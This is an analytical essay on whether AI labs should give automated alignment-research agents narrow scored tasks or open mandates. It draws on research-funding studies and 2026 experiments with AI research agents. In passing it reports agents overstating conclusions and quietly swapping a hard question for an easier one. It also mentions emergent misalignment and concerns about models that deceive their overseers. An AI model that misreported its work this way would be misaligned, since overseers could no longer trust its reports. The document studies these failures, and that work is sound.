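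Suppose a security loses money if more than 20 of its 100 borrowers default. In ordinary years each borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, so there is almost no chance of a loss. But there is a 10% chance that house prices fall everywhere, which would raise each borrower's chance of defaulting to 30%. The overall chance of a loss is therefore about 10%. An analyst with data only from ordinary years could keep refining the 2% estimate without ever discovering this risk. A held-out test from the same years wouldn't help, just as a thousand more mazes with red doors wouldn't.

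### The client who cannot write the brief

Someone in each of these cases understood the subject well enough to see what was wrong with the question. John Wentworth doubts that laboratories will understand alignment well enough when they hand the research to AI systems. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle.

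Wentworth sees three problems for such a client:

- The client doesn't know what to ask for, or even which requests make sense.
- The client can't tell an expert from a confident impostor. With an AI system, this means not knowing which behaviour to reward in training.
- The client doesn't notice when the work has failed, and so can't fix it by trying again.

In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. Colleagues inspect the model's internals and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though the answer was never an assessment of the action. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

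The argument counts against narrow tasks, because a laboratory that misunderstands the problem will set the wrong question, and its agents cannot change it. But the argument also counts against open mandates. If an agent reports that the sycophancy score mixes two different behaviours, the people who have to judge that claim are the ones who missed the problem when they wrote the test. Their ignorance can lead them to set the wrong narrow task or to misjudge the results of an open one.

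A reviewer replied below Wentworth's essay that checking an idea is easier than having it. Someone who would never have worked out why the seven lines are impossible can still follow an explanation. If this weren't generally true, the reviewer notes, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince most of the people who needed to know. The cases above support this reply. Few people would have thought of the maze with red doors, but almost anyone can see the problem once it is described.

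The reply is weaker for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because a false explanation can then be convincing. The reviewer adds that a cautious laboratory that moves one step at a time and reflects on each proposal might benefit from delegation, while a reckless one may ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless plan.

Wentworth recommends that the clients learn more about alignment, and he thinks even partial knowledge would help. He also sees some value in better interfaces. His example is an aircraft whose pilots kept confusing the levers for the flaps and the landing gear until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But that fix required knowing which mistake the pilots were making.

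### Where the bottleneck might be

Work on the question matters more if that work is the bottleneck in the research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), the alignment researcher David Africa claims that it is. He divides alignment work into four categories, according to how easily people can specify and verify a task, how quickly they get feedback, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines.

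| Category | Example | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Run a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a field | Design a new test for sycophancy | Agents may handle week-long experimental projects by mid-2027; theory may take longer |
| C. Formalisation | Define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no sudden jump within 18 months |
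| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Decide what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Most narrow tasks belong in category A or B. Africa argues that the main bottleneck is in C and D, where researchers turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. An AI system can propose 20 ways to formalise a concern, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures it. The weak-to-strong experiment is a good example of category C, since Burns and colleagues had to find a precise question before anyone could work on the answer.

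To illustrate this bottleneck, suppose a project needs ten weeks to find the right question and ten weeks to run the experiments. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 11 weeks instead of 20. Making them another ten times faster saves less than one more week. But if AI help also halves the time spent on the question, as Africa thinks it might, the project takes six weeks instead of 11.

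His evidence for the claim is limited. He reports that three of the five research agendas he considered explicitly say they haven't found the right precise questions, and he describes the quantitative evidence on formalisation as thin. Much of the rest comes from conversations with people at AI laboratories. He also lists developments that could prove him wrong, above all new tools for checking formalisations, for instance by quickly deriving predictions that people can test. Such tools would move some of the work from C to B.

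AI systems were already improving quickly at some of the work in category B. Africa reports that by March the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Every FrontierMath problem is already precisely stated, so this result doesn't count against his claim about formalisation. If anything, faster progress on stated problems makes a supply of good ones more important.

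### Changes of question that begin in ordinary work

Defenders of narrow tasks can reasonably reply that many changes of question begin when incremental work produces a result that doesn't fit. The insecure-code experiment, for example, was a modest addition to a study of self-knowledge. Narrow tasks produce many results, which gives this many chances to happen. If agents are allowed to report and investigate such results, a laboratory might keep most of the benefits of narrow tasks and still learn when its question is wrong.

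How good the reply is depends on how incremental work and changes of paradigm are related. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, proposed a historical study of this and listed five possibilities:

- Incremental work makes almost no difference to when paradigm shifts happen.
- It attracts attention and money to a field, some of which reaches people with more radical ideas.
- It reassures cautious funders, who wouldn't pay for years of work with nothing to show.
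- Most shifts come from attempts at incremental improvement that uncover something deeper, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will do so.
- Most shifts can't happen until incremental work has laid the foundation.

Gao offers these as open questions, and the answer matters a lot for mandates. If the first possibility is right, a laboratory that assigned only narrow tasks would get almost no reframings from them. If the fourth is right, most reframings would start from narrow tasks, and trying to identify revolutionary projects in advance would be largely a waste of time.

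Emergent misalignment fits the fourth possibility almost perfectly. The cockpit case fits fairly well, since pilots' everyday difficulties revealed the fault before the worst accidents did. But Hubinger and colleagues started by noticing that a common way of describing the problem left something out, and Burns and colleagues started from an experiment that nobody could run. Permission to follow up odd results would not have produced either paper, so it reduces what is lost when the question is fixed but does not eliminate the loss.

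An agent also has to be able to do more than note in its final report that something looked odd. If Betley had merely recorded that the model rated its alignment at 40, a busy reader could have attributed the rating to poor calibration. He had to ask the model questions unrelated to code, and his group then had to train comparison models to rule out mundane explanations. An agent would need time and computing power to take the same steps, and a scoring method that didn't penalize them.

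An agent would also need to see odd results. The agents in Anthropic's August study saw only summary scores, so that they couldn't work out hidden answers, but this also hides anomalies in the tests. If 5.9% of a model's answers are alarming and the rest are normal, the average may barely change. Another agent with no stake in the score could read the individual answers to catch such cases.

Most odd results will be bugs or noise, so following them up could take a lot of agent time. Suppose an agent spends four hours on each one. If one in 50 leads to a useful finding, each finding takes 200 agent-hours, a quarter of what Anthropic's April study used in total. If only one in 1,000 does, each finding takes 4,000 agent-hours. Nobody knows the real rate, but a laboratory could estimate it by having its agents log every result they can't explain and following up a random sample.

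## What studies of research funding show

Funders of human science have long chosen between paying for a specified project and paying for a scientist who decides what to work on. Many biomedical researchers in the United States depend on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Applicants describe their questions and methods in advance, and reviewers score the plan. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, instead appoints scientists and lets them change direction. Studies of these two kinds of funding can test the selection argument on people, though AI agents differ from scientists in ways that affect nearly every result.

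### Paying for people or for projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. If they failed a review, it gave them time to wind down. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and were hard to renew for scientists who missed their stated aims.

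HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. The researchers therefore gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed after the appointments. HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics also shifted, with keywords that were newer and differed more from those on their earlier papers.

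Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because total output rose by 39%. Flops therefore made up roughly the same share of papers as before, while the share of top papers rose by about 40%. But a project that fails completely may never produce a paper, and nobody counted those projects.

The study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the money, prestige and expert feedback that also came with an HHMI appointment. HHMI may also have picked rising scientists whose promise didn't yet show in their records. Manso himself later wrote, with Florian Ederer, that studies of this kind are open to the criticism that the incentives weren't assigned independently of the people who received them.

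For an AI laboratory, the most important detail is probably that HHMI gave freedom to investigators who had already earned trust. The results therefore don't show what happens when a funder gives an open mandate to an untested researcher. A laboratory could copy the sequence by widening the mandate of agents that have done well on narrow tasks, but it would have less evidence of how well they choose questions. The HHMI scientists had already been choosing many of their own, whereas an agent that has topped ten leaderboards has only shown that it can raise scores.

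The time scale doesn't carry over either, because a five-year appointment would outlast several generations of models, and it isn't clear how far a model's record applies to its successor. Within one generation, a laboratory that finds a good agent can run a thousand copies of it, which HHMI can't do with a good biologist, but a bad choice would be copied just as widely.

### Why tolerating early failure can encourage exploration

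The HHMI study partly tested a mathematical theory from Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In the theory, a worker can succeed or fail in each of two periods. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability, p₁. A new method has an unknown probability of success, which the worker expects to be E[p₂], lower than p₁. But if the new method succeeds once, the worker raises the estimate to q, which is higher than p₁.

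A worker who explores tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the conventional one. Exploring gives more successes in total than repeating the conventional method if:

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(q − p₁) / (1 + q − p₁)

The term after the minus sign is how much first-period success is worth giving up for the information. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, while the new one has a 40% chance of always working and otherwise never works. The formula gives a threshold of about 33%, so the new method is worth trying. Someone who tries it can expect 1.1 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.0 for someone who never explores.

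Whether the worker will try it depends on the pay. Here is what each choice earns, on average, at $100 per success:

| Successes that earn pay | Conventional method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| First period only | $50 | $40 |
| Both periods | $100 | $110 |
| Second period only | $50 | $70 |

If exploring also costs the worker $15 in extra effort, someone paid for success in both periods no longer gains by exploring ($95, against $100 for the safe method), but someone paid only for late success still does ($55 against $50). An employer who wants exploration should therefore not reward early success, since the safe method produces more of it.

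Sometimes the employer should even reward early failure. In the example, an explorer succeeds twice 40% of the time and a worker who sticks to the conventional method 25% of the time, so two successes are a good sign of exploration. If the conventional method instead works 80% of the time and the new one has a 70% chance of always working, two successes are almost as likely without exploring (64% against 70%), while an early failure is one and a half times as likely from an explorer (30% against 20%). Manso shows that rewarding early failure is then the cheaper way to get exploration, as long as the employer also pays enough for later success that nobody fails on purpose.

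The worker must know how the first attempt went and believe that the employer will keep its promises. For some costs, no series of short contracts can produce exploration. Threatening to dismiss people who fail early discourages idleness, but it can also push them back to the conventional method.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested how pay schemes affect innovation by having people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school district and change nearly everything else, including the price and the colour of the lemonade. The study had 379 participants, of whom 144 were in the main comparison of three pay schemes, with 46 to 51 people in each scheme.

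| Pay | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds, but the experiment ends early if initial profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the experiment ends early | 65% |

People on the fixed wage explored a lot, but only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. So freedom from early judgement seems to have worked better when it was followed by a test. But the experimenters had hidden a better strategy in the game, and a laboratory doesn't know whether there is one to find.

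#### Workers without private costs

Manso's model has an incentive problem only because the worker would rather avoid effort. He points out that if neither method took any effort, employer and worker would want the same thing and would only have to work out how much exploration is worthwhile. An AI agent has no living expenses or career to protect, so a laboratory may be able to get exploration just by asking for it. The laboratory may also watch what the agent does, and Manso notes that an employer who has some evidence of a worker's actions should base pay on those actions as well as on results.

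However, training can bring the problem back. An agent that was rewarded during training only for quick success on given tasks is in much the same position as a person who has only ever been paid for early results. An instruction to explore then has to overcome the habits that training reinforced.

Exploration is more worthwhile when agents are cheap to copy. In Manso's model, a team should sacrifice more early output to explore than a lone worker should, because everyone can use what one member discovers. With 100 agents and a conventional method that works half the time, it is barely worth having one agent try an idea with a 1% chance of always working. The team loses about half a success, and the expected gain from all its members using the discovery is slightly larger. This only helps if the agents try different ideas, since a hundred copies that all think of the same idea explore about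 as much as a single agent.

A more serious limit is that the model assumes everyone will agree afterwards whether a worker's chosen method succeeded. An agent that replaces a flawed sycophancy test with a better one may always score lower on the old test. Waiting longer before evaluating the agent won't help if the laboratory still judges it by the old test.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

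Unlike HHMI, most funders have to judge each project in advance. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how well reviewers do this by running part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers didn't know each other's identities.

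Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, this is good evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that the best explanation is that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults.

Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount. A little novelty raised scores, however, and only the most novel proposals lost points for it. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of how panels choose research and development projects, similarly argues that organisations give projects of intermediate novelty a larger share of the money they request, while too much novelty is hard to appreciate.

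A penalty of about one point could greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding in a competitive field. In the experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers removed differences between proposals and between reviewers. If a reviewer's scores follow a bell curve with that spread and the top sixth of proposals win funding, an ordinary proposal has a 17% chance, while one that loses 1.1 points for its novelty has a chance of about 5%. This is only a rough guide because real panels combine several scores, but the ratio between the two chances is fairly close to the one-in-four disadvantage assumed for reframings in the earlier odds model.

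The experimenters assigned reviewers at random, but they couldn't do the same with novelty. They tried to rule out other explanations statistically, but they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case some of the penalty is good judgement. A novel medical hypothesis also isn't necessarily a reframing, since it may combine two known mechanisms in a new way and still answer the question the funder asked.

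The finding applies most directly to laboratories that use people or AI models to choose between agents' proposals. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because copies of one model probably share more biases than 142 medical researchers do. Hiding the author's identity doesn't remove the effect either, since these reviewers never knew who wrote the proposals.

An AI laboratory could have agents carry out a random sample of the proposals its reviewers rejected, then compare the results with those of approved proposals. Human funders can rarely afford to do this. Scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, according to research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, so nobody learns how those projects would have turned out. For proposals that change the question, people would still have to judge whether the agents' results were any good.

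### Citations that come late

Reviewers have only the proposal to go by, while measures of impact use what happens after publication. These measures can be unfair to novel work if taken too soon. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more credit for unlikely combinations. They tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. Their own summary gives a sample of 1,056,936 articles, while a World Economic Forum summary (2016) gives 773,311 and reports that 11% of papers counted as novel.

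Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tended to have less impact than others early on and more later. Novel papers also varied more in their citation counts and appeared in less prestigious journals than expected, and papers that built on highly novel work were themselves more likely to be highly cited. A funder that counts only the first few years of citations would therefore undervalue novel papers.

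The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory if a reframing gets no credit until other agents have built tests around it. Agents work quickly, so the delay could be weeks instead of years, but the laboratory also makes decisions faster.

Citations are a poor measure of agents' research. Thousands of copies of an agent can cite whatever their shared training makes familiar, and an influential paper can still be wrong. The novelty measure can also miss original work, such as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, which could not have scored as novel because it cites no journals.

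### Whether AI tools narrow the range of topics

The studies described so far are about scientists working without AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, examines what happens when scientists adopt it. The researchers collected 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones used AI. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. On a sample that experts labelled independently, it had an F1-score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of AI papers the model found with the share of its finds that were correct.

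To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how wide an area each sample covered. The typical sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than the typical sample of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

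Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe researchers crowding around popular topics but taking little notice of one another, and so sometimes duplicating work.

Individual scientists nevertheless had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. The study's best explanation for the narrowing was that scientists use AI more on topics with plenty of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used.

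The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Some narrowing may also come with any shared tool. Papers that all use electron microscopes, for example, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of science and share some vocabulary. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect and that their method misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention.

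*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Research that used AI tended to be more novel, both in how it combined existing ideas and in what it studied, and to have more impact in the short and long run. The association depended on how researchers used AI, and novelty of subject was high where they adapted it to their field instead of just importing a tool. Both findings can be true, because each paper may be more unusual than its predecessors while the papers as a group crowd into fewer areas. Hao and colleagues found something similar. The work that followed from a single AI paper was spread slightly more widely (by 3.46%) than the work that followed from a non-AI paper.

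It is unclear how much of this applies to automated researchers. Support vector machines and principal component analysis were among the most common AI methods in the papers. These are decades-old statistical techniques that can't choose a topic, so people chose the topics, partly with their careers in mind. Agents probably also favour topics with rich data, because benchmarks play the same part for them. Anthropic's August experiment, for example, covered only failures that already had suitable tests. An agent without a career might work on topics with less data if its mandate allowed it to, but copies of one model may have topic biases of their own.

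A laboratory could measure this by collecting 1,000 proposals from its agents and 1,000 from its staff and comparing the range of topics in each set. People would also need to read a sample, because two proposals on different topics, such as sycophancy and prompt injection, can both assume that their benchmarks measure the right thing.

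## What automated researchers do with more freedom

Anthropic's two 2026 experiments compared agents given more direction with agents given less. In all of the several comparisons, people chose how to score the agents, so the agents were free only in how they worked. A few other studies gave agents a question without a score, or asked them to find their own question.

### Vague directions in April

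In April, Wen and colleagues set two teams of nine agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. Each agent in the first team started with its own vague research direction, while the second team started with none. The first team improved much faster and finished with a higher score, the 0.97 described earlier.

The researchers also wanted to know how varied the ideas were. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix at each point in the run:

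H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on ideas from family i. Entropy ranges from 0 bits when all nine agents work in one family to about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. If six work on self-training and the other three each try something different, it is about 1.4 bits. The undirected team quickly crowded into a few families, including self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out.

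Writing nine vague directions takes a laboratory almost no work compared with the apparent benefit. However, the experiment had only one team on each side, and the agents in a team read each other's findings, so one agent's lucky early idea could have improved the results of all nine.

Wen and colleagues also describe two comparisons they made while developing their system. They call the results preliminary and didn't confirm them at full scale.

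In one study, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick check, training in full and analysing the results did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. When an idea rested on an untested hypothesis, agents following the workflow still had to go on to planning and a full training run. Agents without a workflow first tested the hypothesis with a small experiment.

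The other comparison replaced the vague directions with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written before the run, and performance was much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that had committed to these ideas wasted computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

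Wen and colleagues suggest that a problem like this may need diverse ideas more than research taste, since an elegant method can lose to a simple one. That is plausible when results can be scored, because a laboratory can try 50 ideas and keep the best without anyone having to recognise it in advance. Someone has to choose among the ideas if there is no score.

### Detailed human ideas in August

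In August, Chen and colleagues tried more specific guidance. They started each of 30 runs from a method that human researchers had proposed, and compared them with 30 runs where agents chose their own direction on the same seven failures. Guided agents had to implement the human method faithfully before trying to improve it. They could bring in other ideas, and could drop the original method if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

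An extra idea from an experienced researcher didn't help the agents, but they had all already read a survey of published research, so this result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless to them.

The researchers also tested whether a team would benefit from several ideas at once. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first, with 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

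Agents working on other failures converged too. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents did switch methods when they found one that scored better. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, for example, they moved from training on example answers to preference optimisation about halfway through. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes a research loop for robot navigation, similarly argues that such loops tend to settle into refining their current best configuration unless something outside them supplies direction.

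Convergence isn't necessarily a fault when the score is fixed, because an agent that has found a good method should probably keep improving it. Across the ten failures, broader exploration wasn't associated with higher scores.

#### Asking for novelty

Chen and colleagues then required less predictable proposals from agents working on two of the failures. An agent could train a model only after an AI judge with web search rated the agent's proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it.

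| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the filter on the benchmark score | higher | about the same |
| Effect of the filter on safety in the audits | worse | much better |

The rise in novelty comes partly from the filter itself, which rejected anything the judge found predictable. But the agents could evidently produce less obvious methods when required to, and their scores did not fall.

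The audits used conversations that the agents had not optimised for. On sycophancy, the filtered run had the higher benchmark score, but its winning method was barely safer than the untrained model. An agent allowed to question the benchmarks could have next studied why a higher score no longer indicated a better model, but these agents could only try to raise the score further.

#### Restricting the technique

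Freedom over the technique did matter in another test on sycophancy. Agents that could only train the model on example answers closed at most 4.5% of the safety gap with data of their choice, and 6.0% with unaltered public data. When they could also train the model to match a better-behaved version of itself, they reached 18.7%. Agents with no restriction on technique reached 26.4%. Limiting agents to the simplest technique would therefore have missed most of the improvement, though each figure comes from a single run.

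### Why directions helped only in April

The April experiment gave agents vague directions and left each to work out a method, while the August experiment gave them somebody else's finished method, which they had to implement first. Vague directions may lead agents to try different approaches without committing them to ideas that don't work. This fits the preliminary April result, in which ready-made ideas did badly, although Claude wrote those ideas.

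The August agents also left their starting points quickly. They shared a leaderboard and could copy whatever was winning, so their five different ideas soon converged on one. But the April agents shared their findings too, and the directed team stayed varied, so sharing can't fully explain the convergence.

The agents may also have had less to gain from variety in August, because sycophancy and jailbreaks already have established treatments, which they could find in the survey. In April, the best of the four established methods had recovered only 23% of the performance gap, so the agents had more reason to try other methods. The August agents also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6, and may have needed less help.

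The April difference may also have been partly luck. The large benefit in April was found by comparing just two teams, while August's finding of no benefit rests on 60 runs plus 21 teams. Repeating the April comparison several times would show whether the benefit is real. Giving the August agents vague directions would show whether vagueness made the directions useful.

None of these comparisons tested an open mandate, because people chose the question and the score. August's result suggests that agents may no longer need experienced researchers to suggest training methods for well-measured faults. They may still need people to decide which faults to measure.

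### A question without a score

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to build a system next that sets its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question but no score to optimize. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, they gave an agent the central question and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors,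 web access and $3,000 for model use.

The first question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was how to warn users when a model for analysing tables of data has become materially less accurate on new data. The alarm had to use special features of that kind of model.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to these things in particular:

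- The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data without good reason. The personality paper, for instance, studied five main traits that seemed chosen because they were easy to tell apart.
- The conclusions went beyond the evidence. After a few signals from inside the model had failed, the second agent concluded that no internal signal could work.
- The papers added little to earlier research, and the reviewers found them very hard to read.

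Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. They were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews. The agents did the engineering with almost no help. One agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly, a potentially interesting result about emergent misalignment.

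Both agents stopped exploring too early when their first ideas failed. The personality agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five. Within 14 hours, the alarm agent had rejected all six approaches it had considered, based on small experiments. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach.

The problem persisted despite plenty of criticism. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of themselves that knew nothing of the failed approach, but rarely did. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

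In a sense, the alarm agent did change its question when it couldn't build the alarm. It wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. A proof of impossibility would have been a valuable reframing, but the agent had only a handful of failed attempts as evidence. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't give up, which may have encouraged this. The agent was still honest about its experiments, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking in either run.

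A second attempt at the alarm question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same outcome. This agent found more realistic data, but it spent most of its $3,000 trying different hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write up the result.

This is the most direct evidence about research judgement so far, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leading members are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Africa had argued in March that research judgement would be hard to automate. But the reviewers' objections are specific, and the AI reviewers made many of them too. The original authors had spent much longer on their questions than the agents' six days, but more time alone would probably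 not have rescued the agents' papers, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

### Agents that search where measuring is easy

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a better result. Du and Chung used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other. The agents received the main question from each of three conference papers, but not the findings, and had no internet access. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts, and an AI grader checked how many of these parts the agents rediscovered.

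On average, the agents recovered 62.7% of the parts. Two other research systems, using models from the same group and the same amount of time for experiments, recovered between 14% and 21%. How a laboratory organises agents can therefore matter a great deal.

Station had two features to stop agents from switching to easier questions. A supervising agent made each of the others commit to a research proposal for a set period. Agents also had to stop periodically and consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. One agent studying how a game-playing model represents walls realised that this had little to do with the question, which was whether the model plans ahead. It switched to studying the boxes the model has to push. Without the two features, the share of findings recovered on this question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about eight of the eleven to about six.

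The agents still preferred what was easy to measure, a tendency known as the streetlight effect. When asked how a type of neural network represents the passing of time, they often tried to improve the network's memory instead, which they could measure, although nobody had given them a memory score to raise. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings on this question and rarely explained how the network suddenly forgets old information.

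Du and Chung also asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond it. The author rated 18 of them only 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and an author may undervalue directions that differ from the published ones. The main measure has a similar bias, since an agent gets no credit for an excellent finding that the original paper doesn't contain.

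Station did better on a question about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that likes cats can generate lists of numbers that make a second model like cats too. The agents found that the transfer grew and then shrank as they increased the number of adjustable parameters in the second model. They investigated why and found that they could restore the transfer by training only the early layers. Du and Chung believe this last result is new. The agents followed up a surprising result with further experiments, as Betley's group did with insecure code, but people had chosen the topic and suggested general lines of investigation.

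### Letting agents choose the question

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent decide what to study. People set at most a broad area, and the agent listed possible questions, picked one and carried out the research. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the instructions and recorded how the questions changed.

| Where the instructions told the agent to look | The questions it considered | The study it chose |
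|---|---|---|
| No area given | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for it | Silent errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
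| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking documents in a search system |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring chemicals in drinking water |

The agent given no research area considered only two questions and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In another run, 7 of the 15 questions were about storage, compression and similar limits. The agent's instructions had imposed limits like these on it, so it seems to have taken these topics from its own working conditions.

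Fujimura also changed other instructions and sometimes the model, so these were not controlled comparisons. But the shifts are large, and a laboratory that asks an agent what most needs study should expect the wording of the request to influence the answer. It could word the request in several ways and see which proposals keep appearing, but repetition alone doesn't prove that a proposal is important. Two of Fujimura's runs produced seven closely matching questions, although neither agent could see the other's work.

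In the final version, the agent had to check whether its main result would follow from definitions alone, whether someone had already done the work, and whether the answer would change anyone's decision. It also asked another model for criticism. All five final runs produced a complete paper without human research advice, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop. Human experts would still need to assess whether the questions were good, but the runs do show that agents can follow a procedure to reject questions they judge weak.

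### Whether the agent or the mandate is the limit

Agents may rarely improve on the questions people give them because they lack the ability, or because people almost always give them narrow tasks. If they lack the ability, a laboratory loses little by fixing the question in advance. The evidence supports the first explanation more strongly, although it also shows that the setting matters.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents time, money, instructions to explore and repeated criticism, but the agents still didn't rethink their approach. The agents in Station were not given a score to raise, but they often looked for one anyway. Both studies suggest that a more open mandate alone would lead these systems to few good reframings and some bad ones. An agent that turns "build an alarm" into "no alarm is possible", or "explain this memory" into "improve this memory", has replaced a hard question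 with one it can answer. A laboratory that gives agents a more open mandate has to be able to spot this substitution.

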